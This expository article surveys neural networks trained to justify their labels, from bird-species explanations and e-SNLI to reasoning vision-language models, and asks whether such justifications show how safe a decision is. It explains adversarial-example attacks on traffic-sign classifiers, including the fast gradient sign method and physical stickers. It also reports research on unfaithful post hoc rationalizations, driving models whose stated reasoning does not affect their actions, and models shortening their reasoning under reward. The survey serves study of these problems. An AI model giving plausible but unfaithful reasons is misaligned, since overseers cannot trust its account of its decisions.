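# Neural networks trained to justify their classifications, and what the justifications show about safety

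## Background: classifiers, justifications and safe decisions

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Over the past decade, researchers have trained some classifiers to output a reason along with the label, in the form of a sentence, a set of decisive inputs, or a list of named concepts. The reason usually makes the decision easier for a person to accept, but it is much less clear whether it helps them judge how safe the decision is.

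### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier does its arithmetic in layers. The first layer holds the pixel values, each later layer computes new numbers (activations) from the layer before, and the last layer holds one number per label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest number. The arithmetic uses adjustable constants called weights. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) worked with a network for handwritten digits that has 600,810 weights and a network for photographs that has more than 138 million.

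A training program sets the network's weights. Engineers choose a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels that people gave to a set of training examples. A common choice is the cross-entropy, which is −log p for an example where the network gives probability p to the right label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 43 classes of a well-known collection of German traffic signs has a loss of log 43, about 3.8. If it puts 0.9 on the right class, the loss is about 0.1. The program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

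Training produces a function that fits the examples and usually also fits new images that resemble them. Huang and colleagues describe the target as human perception, an ideal function that gives every image the label a person would give it. The network approximates this function from finitely many examples, and the loss covers only those examples. Engineers can smooth the function between examples, but gaps remain.

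An adversarial example is an image that falls into such a gap. It lies so close to a correctly classified image that a person would label the two alike, yet the network gives it a different label. The calculus behind training also offers a cheap way to find such images. One holds the weights fixed, works out for each pixel whether a slight increase would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by a small step ε in the direction that raises it:

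x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image and J is the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014. Huang and colleagues ran it on 500 handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A step of 0.1 changed the label of 17.5% of the digits and a step of 0.4 did so for 97.2%, though 0.4 is a large change to an image.

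Their own program searches more widely for small changes, and they tested it on a network that classifies German traffic signs. The network labelled one image a stop sign with confidence 1.0, the maximum. After about 20 minutes, the program found a slightly altered version that the network labelled a speed limit of 30, with confidence 0.79. The program took only seconds to alter an image of an 80 speed limit so that the network labelled it a limit of 30. The network's confidence in that wrong label was 0.99, so its confidence is evidently a poor warning of error.

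Those changes were digital, but an attacker can also alter the sign itself. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an algorithm that designs markings to work under varied physical conditions. Its markings made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Cars on the market have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial vehicle models with stickers meant to hide a sign from the car. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, although an attack worked every time against certain functions. One likely cause of the low success rate is that many cars store a sign from when they first detect it until they pass it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach.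 This protection comes from the system around the classifier and doesn't make the individual label, which a justification is meant to explain, any more reliable.

### Justification and introspective explanation

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a network that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence supporting its answer. They distinguish two kinds of explanation. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the label, such as saying that a bird is a western grebe "because it has red eyes". An introspective explanation describes how the network arrived at the label, such as "because filter 2 has a high activation". A filter is a small pattern detector inside the network.

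A reader can check the first sentence, which is about the bird, in a bird book, but would need access to the network to check the second, which is about the network. Suppose that most training photographs of grebes show open water, and that the classifier has come to rely on the water. The sentence about red eyes would still be true of the bird and a good justification for the label, even though the eyes played no part in the decision. It would mislead only a reader who took it as an account of how the classifier decided, which is a natural reading of a sentence that contains the word "because".

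Hendricks and colleagues chose justification because it may be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision. They hope later models will look "deeper" into networks and begin to explain their internal mechanisms.

The distinction between introspective explanation and justification is older than deep learning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) credits William Swartout's XPLAIN of 1983 as one of the first systems to make it. XPLAIN was an expert system, a program that reasons with knowledge taken from human specialists. The difference mattered for MYCIN, an earlier medical program. One of MYCIN's rules held that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. MYCIN could display this rule as the one it had applied, which is an accurate introspective explanation. It could not offer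 a justification, because it contained no information on why living in the valley should lead to a fungal infection.

Anyone with access to a neural network can print every activation, but the printout means little to a reader. Training the network to write a fluent sentence about the evidence is comparatively easy.

Mueller and colleagues also warn that justifications can deceive, because they may be meant to win acceptance for a result. They give the example of an argument from authority, in which a system cites the eminence of the physicians behind it and may gain users without helping them understand its limits. The demand for reasons has long been separate from the demand for correctness. In one ranking of 15 abilities wanted in medical diagnostic systems, the ability to explain decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

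A network can also produce both kinds of explanation at once, which makes it possible to compare them. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) presents a model trained to answer questions about images and justify the answers in words. The model computes two attention maps, which are sets of weights over the regions of the image. It uses one to choose the answer and the other to write the justification. For a photograph of a skier, the map for the answer "Skiing" concentrates on the skis and the legs, while the map for the justification highlights other evidence, which the sentence mentions. Park and colleagues conclude that the model need not use the same evidence to decide and to justify, and they allow that the text may not directly reflect the decision process.

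### Trained and post hoc explanations

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks that produce a prediction and an explanation together from post hoc methods, which apply a separate explainer to an already trained network. Other terms for the first group are "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design".

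LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is probably the best-known post hoc method. It samples inputs near the one being explained, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple linear model whose large coefficients mark the important features. Because LIME needs only outputs, it works for any classifier. However, the explanation describes the fitted model, which may match the classifier badly, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting itself introduces uncertainty. Another common post hoc method, the saliency map, shades each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it.

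An explanation is not necessarily closer to the truth about a network because the network was trained to give it. The sentence generator of Hendricks and colleagues is a trained component, but it receives the predicted label as an input, so the label is settled before the generator produces its first word. Ji and colleagues similarly point out that adding a component that outputs importance scores for a network's inputs does not guarantee that the scores are meaningful, and that designers have to impose further constraints. Conversely, LIME is post hoc but aims to describe what the classifier responds to.

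*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) sets a stricter condition in training. The network learns to output, with each label, a small set of input features that should suffice for that label. Unlike a justification such as "because it has red eyes", this is a claim about the network's behaviour, so it can be tested and refuted by observing that behaviour.

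### The remark that connects explanation to safety

In the introduction to the 2017 revision of *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues note a trend towards "explainable AI", in which systems learn justifications as well as labels. They hold that the safety of a decision still reduces to the correct behaviour of the learned component, and observe that methods for verifying such components were little studied.

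They cite two works for the trend. The paper by Park and colleagues fits the description exactly, since its training data included people's written justifications. LIME fits only loosely, because the only thing learned alongside the label is the small linear model, and the classifier has finished training before LIME begins. The argument still holds, because it does not depend on how the explanation is produced. If a car's controller acts on the label "speed limit 30", the car drives on past the stop sign whatever sentence accompanies the label.

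A person might read the sentence, notice that it does not fit the scene, and step in. Safety would then depend on the reader as well as the network, and on the sentence being wrong in a way the reader can see.

"Little studied" was a fair description at the time. Reviewing earlier work, Huang and colleagues mention one method that could handle only six neurons and a newer one demonstrated on networks with 300 units of a common type. Their own digit network had 630,016.

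The field has since grown considerably. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest, held since 2020, that ranked 13 tools in its latest round. One set of test problems checks whether networks that classify German traffic signs keep the same label when every pixel may change by up to a stated amount. Another uses vision transformers, a more modern design, but its creators had to cut the networks down to two or three layers so that the tools could handle them. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

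None of this verification work concerns justifications themselves, and the remark leaves open what a justification could contribute. Suppose a classifier outputs "stop sign, because it is a red octagon". This justification reflects the decision if the colour and shape determined the label. But the network may have relied on something else, such as the pole, and produced the sentence because similar sentences accompanied stop signs in training.

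Even if the sentence reflects the decision on this image, it does not guarantee how the network will behave on nearby inputs. A slightly altered image can still show a red octagon but receive the label "speed limit 30", so the stated reason can be present without producing the original label. LIME does test neighbouring inputs, but only a sample of them, and an adversarial example can lie between the sampled points.

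Finally, a proof can check a justification only if the justification is stated precisely. Huang and colleagues point out that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the standard of correctness is human perception. They substitute a mathematical condition, that the label stays the same throughout a stated region around the input. A justification such as "It is a red octagon" has no agreed translation into pixel values, whereas a list of pixels that suffice for the label does. Whether anyone can prove a network's justifications right or wrong therefore depends largely on their form.

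## Training a network to justify its label in words

The bird-classification network of Hendricks and colleagues is a good example of how a network learns to write justifications, because most of its parts have counterparts in current systems.

### The bird network

The photographs come from a standard collection of 11,788 images of 200 North American bird species. Other researchers had gathered five sentences describing each image, with details such as a cone-shaped beak or red feathers. The classifier had already learned to recognize the species, and it names the right one for 84% of images.

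For each photograph, the sentence generator receives 8,192 numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer, which summarise the image. It also receives the predicted label, coded as a list of numbers that reflects how a captioning network describes birds of that species. The generator then writes one word at a time, using these inputs and the words so far to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary and drawing the next word according to those probabilities.

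Two terms guide the training. The relevance loss rewards the generator for predicting the sentences that people wrote:

L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

Here N is the number of examples in a batch, wₜ is word t of the human sentence, I is the image, C is the species, and p is the probability that the generator gives to the next word. This is the cross-entropy that also trains classifiers, applied to words. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but the loss needs one, since training makes it as small as possible.)

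A generator could score well on this loss with sentences like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which is true of many species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for distinctive sentences. They trained a separate network, the sentence classifier, to guess the species from a human sentence without seeing the photograph, and then froze its weights. When the generator writes a sentence w̃, its reward is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the right species:

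R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

The reward applies to the whole sentence because often only a combination of features distinguishes one species from another. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird.

Training minimises the combined objective

L_R − λ · E[R_D(w̃)]

where E is the average over all the sentences the generator might write for this image and species, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

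The second term is hard to train on because training relies on measuring how the objective changes when each weight changes slightly. A small change in a weight shifts the word probabilities slightly, but the sampled sentence either stays the same or becomes a different one, so the reward for a single sentence has no usable slope. The average reward over all possible sentences does have a slope, but there are far too many sentences to sum over.

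REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning (training by rewards for outputs instead of by examples of correct ones), gets round this. The average reward is the sum of p(w̃) · R_D(w̃) over all sentences. Only p(w̃) depends on the generator's weights, and the slope of p equals p times the slope of log p. Hence

∇E[R_D(w̃)] = E[R_D(w̃) · ∇log p(w̃)]

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is again an average over sentences, so a program can estimate it from the sentences that the generator actually draws. It draws a sentence, looks up the reward, and makes that sentence more likely in proportion to the reward. Suppose the sentence classifier gives the right species a probability of 0.02 after reading about grey wings and 0.5 after reading about a rare marking. The sentence with the rare marking then counts 25 times as much in the update.

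### How good the sentences were

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full network with four reduced versions, which lack the image, the label or the reward.

| Version | Generator sees | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (of 200) | Expert rank (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | label | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | image | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
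| Explanation-label | image and label | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | image | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Full explanation | image and label | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

METEOR and CIDEr measure how much a generated sentence's wording overlaps with the human sentences for the same image. METEOR counts synonyms as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases. Class similarity is the CIDEr score against all the human sentences for the species, and class rank is the average position of the correct species when all 200 species are ranked by that score. For the last column, two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 images by how well each explained the label. Lower is better in both rank columns.

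The full network came first on every measure, but the bird watchers preferred it only slightly. Its mean rank was 2.78, and ranking the five versions at random would give an average of 3. The definition version came second at 2.92, though it doesn't use the photograph and produces the same sentence for every bird of a species. For one downy woodpecker, that sentence includes a red spot on the head that the bird lacks. (Descriptions are second in the paper's text but fourth in its table.) With two raters and 91 images, the difference between 2.78 and 2.92 could well be chance.

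The improvement looks more impressive when measured by the sentence classifier, which named the right species from 59.13% of the full network's sentences and 22.32% of the plain descriptions. However, Hendricks and colleagues call this measure unfair because training pushed the generator to raise this score. The generated sentences even score far higher than those written by people, from which the classifier recognises the species only about 22% of the time. Some of the gain must come from mentioning distinguishing features. But the generator also knows the label, so it can earn reward by listing the species' typical features whether or not they are visible. Only the relevance loss pushes it to describe the photograph.

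The training data imposes a more basic limit. The people who wrote the sentences described birds without being asked why each bird belonged to its species, and their sentences do not name the species. The system puts "This is a western grebe because" in front of the generated words, so the "because" comes from a template rather than from anything the network learned.

The generator learned which visible features people mention for birds of a given look and species. Neither term of the objective depends on how the classifier reached its label, so a sentence about a grebe's red eyes earns the same reward even if the classifier relied on the water in the photograph. The classifier also mislabels about one photograph in six, and the generator then writes a sentence for the wrong species in equally confident wording.

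Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, obtained distinctive sentences from the same kind of descriptions without any reward. They trained an ordinary generator that sees the image and a species name. To explain why image I shows species c and not a similar species d, their search looks for the sentence s with the highest value of

λ · log p(s | c, I) + (1 − λ) · log [p(s | c, I) / p(s | d, I)]

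where λ now lies between 0 and 1. The ratio penalises words that would suit both species. When the task is to tell a black-throated blue warbler from a black-and-white warbler, the white belly that they share drops out and the blue throat takes its place. Vedantam and colleagues also collected 3,161 test cases in which people described a bird so that nobody would confuse it with a named rival. Such sentences come closer to reasons, but they explain the difference between two species. The project explicitly did not aim to explain a classifier's decisions.

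### Learning from reasons that people wrote

Training on actual reasons required new data. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), from the same group as *Attentive Explanations*, presented two sets of human-written justifications. One of them, ACT-X, covers 18,030 photographs of 397 activities. Annotators saw each photograph with its correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words, without naming the activity. They wrote three justifications for each photograph.

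VQA-X has 41,817 justifications for answers to questions about images. It leaves out questions that need little explanation, such as the colour of a banana, and favours those that people judged too hard for a child under nine. It also includes pairs of similar images for which the same question, such as whether the water is calm, has different answers. A network that has only memorised what to mention for a type of question will do badly on these pairs.

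The network first answers the question. It then combines its answer with the question and the image to compute an attention map over a 14 × 14 grid, which marks where the evidence lies. A sentence generator uses the image features, weighted by this map, to write the justification. Training uses only the correct answers and the written justifications, so the network learns to locate the evidence without human examples of where it is.

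Park and colleagues asked people to compare generated justifications with human ones for 1,000 correctly answered examples from each dataset. On ACT-X, two out of three judges rated 38.2% of the generated justifications at least as good as the human ones. The same network trained on descriptions reached 22.9%, and the bird network's design, also trained on descriptions, reached 17.4%. On VQA-X, training on justifications instead of descriptions raised the share from 34.5% to 45.1%. Training on descriptions therefore worked less well, even for the limited goal of satisfying a reader.

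Park and colleagues had people mark the regions that justify the correct answer, then computed how well each of the network's maps agreed with the marks, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. On the activity photographs, the map the network used to choose its answer scored 0.01, while the justification map, which it made after choosing, scored 0.39. Learning to write reasons evidently teaches a network to point where people would point, but the improvement is in the map made after the decision.

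In a further test, people had to guess whether the network had answered correctly. They saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the network's own answer, which was right half the time. They guessed correctly in 57.5% of cases on VQA-X and 51.5% on ACT-X without an explanation, and in 70.0% and 80.5% with the full explanation. The explanation probably helped partly because it revealed the network's answer. The network generates its justification to fit its answer, so a sentence about vacuuming under a photograph of another activity shows that the answer was wrong. Participants could spot the mismatch because they knew the correct answer, which users usually don't.

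Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) did the same for text on a much larger scale in *e-SNLI*, starting from 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes the adult walking away empty-handed, the label is "contradiction", and the human explanation is that holding a stick requires hands.

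The 6,325 paid annotators saw the label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote a sentence explaining it that used at least half of those words. Many used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", so the researchers searched for these and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. They estimated the remaining error rate at 9.62% from a sample of 1,000.

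One motive for the collection was that networks can often guess these labels from superficial clues. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis tend to go with contradiction, and a network given only the hypothesis, without the premise, can get 67% of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues trained such a network to write explanations and scored the first 100, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The network scored 6.83 out of 100, while a version trained only to predict labels got 66 of the same 100 labels right. Correct explanations are thus much harder to produce from superficial clues than correct labels, at least for networks of that generation.

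They then built networks that see both sentences. One predicts the label and writes an explanation for it. Its training loss is

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

and α = 0.6 gave the best label accuracy on validation data. The network got 83.96% of the test labels right, against 84.01% for the same design without explanations, so the explanations cost nothing in accuracy. They were mostly bad, however. Among the 80 correctly labelled pairs in the first 100, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct.

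An automatic score would have missed this failure. On BLEU, another measure of overlapping wording, the network's explanations scored 22.40 against two human references, almost the same as the 22.51 for a third human explanation. *e-SNLI* therefore relies on human reading, as does later work. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls the collection the first significant step towards explainable inference but considers its automatic scoring unreliable, and notes that researchers usually check 50 to 100 explanations by hand. The bird network's METEOR and CIDEr scores also measure overlapping wording, so they are suspect for the same reason.

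The explanations also generalized poorly. On a collection with more varied kinds of text, the network still got 57.16% of the labels right, well above the one third expected from guessing among three labels, but only 1.92% of its explanations for correct labels were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic.

### Three orders of computation

Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order, training one network to write an explanation from the two sentences and another to predict the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell slightly, to 81.59%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%. A version with attention had a label accuracy of 81.71% and gave correct explanations 64.27% of the time. The researchers had selected the label-first network for its labels and the explanation-first ones for their text, so the order may not account for all of the difference.

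The bird network, the network of Park and colleagues and the label-first version of *e-SNLI* all choose a label first and then generate a sentence to justify it, so the sentence cannot change that label. The label does affect the sentence, as Hendricks and colleagues showed by giving their generator the wrong species, which changed the colours in its sentences to match. Generating reasons can affect labelling only during training, and only if the classifier and the generator share layers, because the explanation loss then adjusts those layers too. In *e-SNLI*, sharing layers did not change label accuracy, but it made the shared layers significantly more useful for four of ten other language tasks and less useful for one.

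In the strict explanation-first design that Camburu and colleagues built, one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. A change to the input can therefore alter the label only by altering the explanation, which no label-first design guarantees. But the label may depend more on the explanation's wording than on its content. The second network recovered the label from human explanations 96.83% of the time, and a phrase like "just because" already suggests that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. In one test pair, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a sandwich. All three networks tested, two of them explanation-first, correctly answered "contradiction", but two of the three explanations scored zero, so at least one explanation-first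 network reached the right label from a worthless explanation.

In a looser form, the part of the network that chooses the label receives both the explanation and the original input. The explanation can then influence the label, but the network can also base the label on the input alone.

**Both together.** Spinks and Moens (2019), in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to turn a chest X-ray into a single list of numbers, from which a decoder produces both a diagnosis and a caption. The caption cannot correct the diagnosis, but both depend on the same numbers, so they will tend to agree. For the same reason their agreement is poor confirmation, since an error in the shared numbers will spoil both. (The separation isn't perfect: the decoder writes the diagnosis as its first word and continues from there, which makes the last step label-first.)

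The system also generates an X-ray showing what the nearest alternative diagnosis would look like. Three clinicians rated how well the evidence explained the diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave this combination 2.39 on average and saliency maps 1.31. They agreed with the diagnoses about equally often under both methods, 88% and 89% of the time. The task was easy because it had only two labels, "normal" and "enlarged heart", and about 84% of the data was normal. The system's accuracy of about 91% is therefore a modest improvement on always answering "normal".

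### Vision-language models that reason before they answer

The recurrent networks behind these results are now outdated. A developer who wants a classifier that explains its labels now usually starts from a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model can name the species and give its reasons in one output. Most current versions write the reason before the label and still have access to the image when they write the label, which is the looser form of reason-then-label.

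Training typically has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written examples of reasoning. In the second, the model generates several outputs for each image, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This stage uses the same identity as REINFORCE, but compares each output's reward with the average for the same image.

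He, Geng and Peng (2026), in *Fine-R1*, applied the method to the same 200 bird species, along with aircraft, cars, dogs, flowers and pets. They had a larger model write example reasoning that analyses the image, lists candidates, compares them and picks one. They gave it the correct answer when it extracted the visual details used in the reasoning, and kept only the outputs that reached that answer, which left 404 examples. On multiple-choice questions, the trained model correctly identified 90.50% of birds from species it had seen in training and 87.54% from unseen species. A similar model without this training scored 70.54% and 66.29%.

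He and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of knowledge that the model already had, because the visual features in a smaller version of the model were barely more informative than before. Their second stage includes a term that pushes the model to respond differently when a photograph of the most similar species replaces the original. This term resembles the ratio of Vedantam and colleagues, but swaps the image instead of the name.

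Researchers disagree about whether writing reasons helps a network label accurately. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a small model to classify aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. Its average accuracy was 80.2% when trained on answers alone and 72.0% when trained on answers with reasons written by GPT-4o. Most of the gap comes from the cars, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 52.3%, while flowers and pets hardly changed. Longer reasons went with lower accuracy, and reasons got shorter during reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the answer. The best model, at 86.5%, was given an extra reward for keeping its reasoning to ten characters or fewer, which is too short for a justification.

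The two studies differ in base model, examples and training method, so they don't contradict each other outright. But if the reward depends only on the label, training preserves the reason only to the extent that it helps the network produce the right label. A developer who wants readable reasons has to reward them separately.

For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), Myronenko, Yang and colleagues had radiologists think aloud while reading X-rays, for 7 to 12 minutes per case. These explanations are the closest thing in this literature to real reasons, but they covered only 100 cases, so the researchers had a language model rewrite 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. The rewriting adds material that isn't in the original reports. In the paper's printed example, the original mentions a chest tube, air and fluid around the right lung, and an enlarged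 heart. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe is open and the ribs are normal.

For the second stage they used this reward:

r = r_cor · r_fmt + r_len

The term r_cor is the number of findings on both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the reference has fluid and an enlarged heart and the model reports fluid and a fracture, r_cor is 1/3. The term r_fmt is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The term r_len penalizes outputs shorter than 400 tokens (word pieces). Myronenko and colleagues added it because the model quickly learned to shorten its reasoning once the list was correct.

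Training with this reward improved the labels, even though the reward doesn't check whether the reasoning is true. On X-rays from a different hospital system, the average F1 score for five key findings rose from 48.5 after fine-tuning to 60.6 after reinforcement learning. (F1 balances missed findings against false alarms and has a maximum of 100.) In one case the model wrongly reported a collapsed lung and, when asked, named a chest drain as its evidence. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so the two probably occur together in the training data. The model's answer helped the researchers understand the error.

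*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar sequence of fine-tuning, practice in "thinking" and reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that is also rewarded for its reasoning. The model has to give the coordinates of each region it discusses and what it finds there, and a program checks both. Rewarding the reasoning and the final report together worked substantially better than rewarding either alone. Without a joint check on coordinates and findings, the model tended to repeat the same findings for different regions. Such checks make the stated reasoning more accurate about the patient, but they don't show that the report depends on that reasoning.

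Researchers have tested that dependence directly in driving models, which take in camera images, write out their reasoning and produce a planned path instead of a label. The reasons used to train these models are often reconstructed. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), a program extracts what a recorded car did, such as slowing to a stop, and several vision-language models propose why, given the scene. The program keeps the reason they agree on most. The human driver's actual reason is unknown, and the paper acknowledges that the same movement can have different causes.

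*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two driving models by replacing their reasoning with text calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its camera images or the record of its own recent motion. For one of the models, AlpaMayo-1.5, the reasoning had no measurable effect in any condition. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly finds, across four models, that changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. These models write the reason before the action, but in effect they compute the two in parallel, so the order in which they appear is weak evidence that the reason influenced the action.

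One response, described in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), is to give the model a positive reward when it is more confident in its planned path after its own reasoning than after text that implies a different manoeuvre. This should make the path more sensitive to the reasoning, but a model could also earn the reward by choosing a path first and then writing reasoning to fit it.

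## Whether a justification reflects the decision

The bird network's sentence generator takes a species label as one of its inputs, so an experimenter can supply a false label and see what it writes. Hendricks and colleagues gave it photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, both labelled "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species. The sentence for the swallow mentioned a red belly, which the bird does not have. The sentence for the oriole listed a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. The oriole is yellow-orange, which is close to red and yellow, and Hendricks and colleagues infer that the picture still had some influence.

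The label can evidently lead the generator to mention features that the photograph lacks. The classifier never decided that the swallow was a painted bunting, so the generator had no decision to report, but it still wrote a justification in the usual form. Its sentences describe how a given label might fit a given picture, even when the label is correct. Sentences for correct labels mostly sound right, but a reader who can't see the photograph can't tell which details came from it and which came from the label.

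Vedantam and colleagues draw a similar line. They distinguish explaining why a model thinks an image belongs to a class from describing why the image belongs to the class the model predicted. They call the second kind of account post hoc, and set their own project apart from "rationalizations for classification decisions". (Post hoc here means only that the sentence comes after the label.)

### Plausible and faithful

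*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

A justification can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. If a classifier recognises grebes by the water around them, a sentence about red eyes is plausible but unfaithful. The sentence "because there is open water in the picture" would be faithful, but a bird watcher would not accept it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human explanations, whose output may be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. The bird network uses this kind of generator. They worry most about cases like a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant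 will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Usefulness cannot measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. By this standard, the bird watchers' rankings and the comparisons with human-written justifications measured only plausibility.

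Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will always diverge from it on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. Nobody can look up a network's true reasons, so researchers mostly work out what a faithful explanation would imply and test whether it holds.

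### Noise and contradictions

If a justification reflects the decision, the label and the reason should depend on each other inside the network. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested this on T5, a pretrained text network with 220 million weights, which they trained to output a label and a reason together. They added random noise to the numbers that encode the input and measured how much noise it took to disrupt each output. One question from CoS-E, a collection of common-sense questions, asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a noise variance of 15, the network answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At 20 it no longer gave that answer, and its reason became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Over the whole collection, label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and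 the quality of the reasons reached its minimum at 20.

In a second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues identified the input words that most affected the label, masked them and retrained the network. This worsened the network's reasons more than masking random words did. Masking the words that most affected the reasons likewise reduced label accuracy more than random masking did.

T5 passed both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary, not sufficient. The noise test also seems easy to pass, because both outputs depend on the same encoded input, and noise that garbles it will probably garble both. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object that the thresholds for calling the two outputs similarly robust are loosely defined.

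Another approach is to look for contradictions between a network's explanations. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, attacked *e-SNLI*'s explanation-first network with attention. For each explanation, a program wrote contradictory statements by deleting "not" or switching to another label's template. A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations to hypotheses, then kept the premise and proposed a new hypothesis that might lead the first network to produce one of those statements.

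In one case, the premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the network answered "entailment", with the justification that snowboarding is done outside. For the hypothesis that the guy is outside, it answered "contradiction", with the justification that snowboarding is not done outside. The researchers had found no such conflicts when they looked by hand, but the search, starting from 9,824 test pairs, found 540 distinct pairs of conflicting justifications. A manual check of 100 suggested that 82% involved realistic hypotheses, which leaves about 443, or 4.51% of the test pairs.

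A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, as the paper acknowledges. A network might detect a dog in a picture when asked one question, miss it when asked another, and report both results accurately. The attacked network computes its label from the explanation alone. The snowboarding explanation is false, but it produced the wrong label, so it may be a faithful account of a bad decision.

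### Words that change the label

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations omit words that changed the label. The researchers inserted a word or short phrase into the input and, if the label changed, checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of the inserted words. In one example, the premise describes a musician in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the label from "neutral" to "contradiction", which is reasonable, but the network's explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of "blue".

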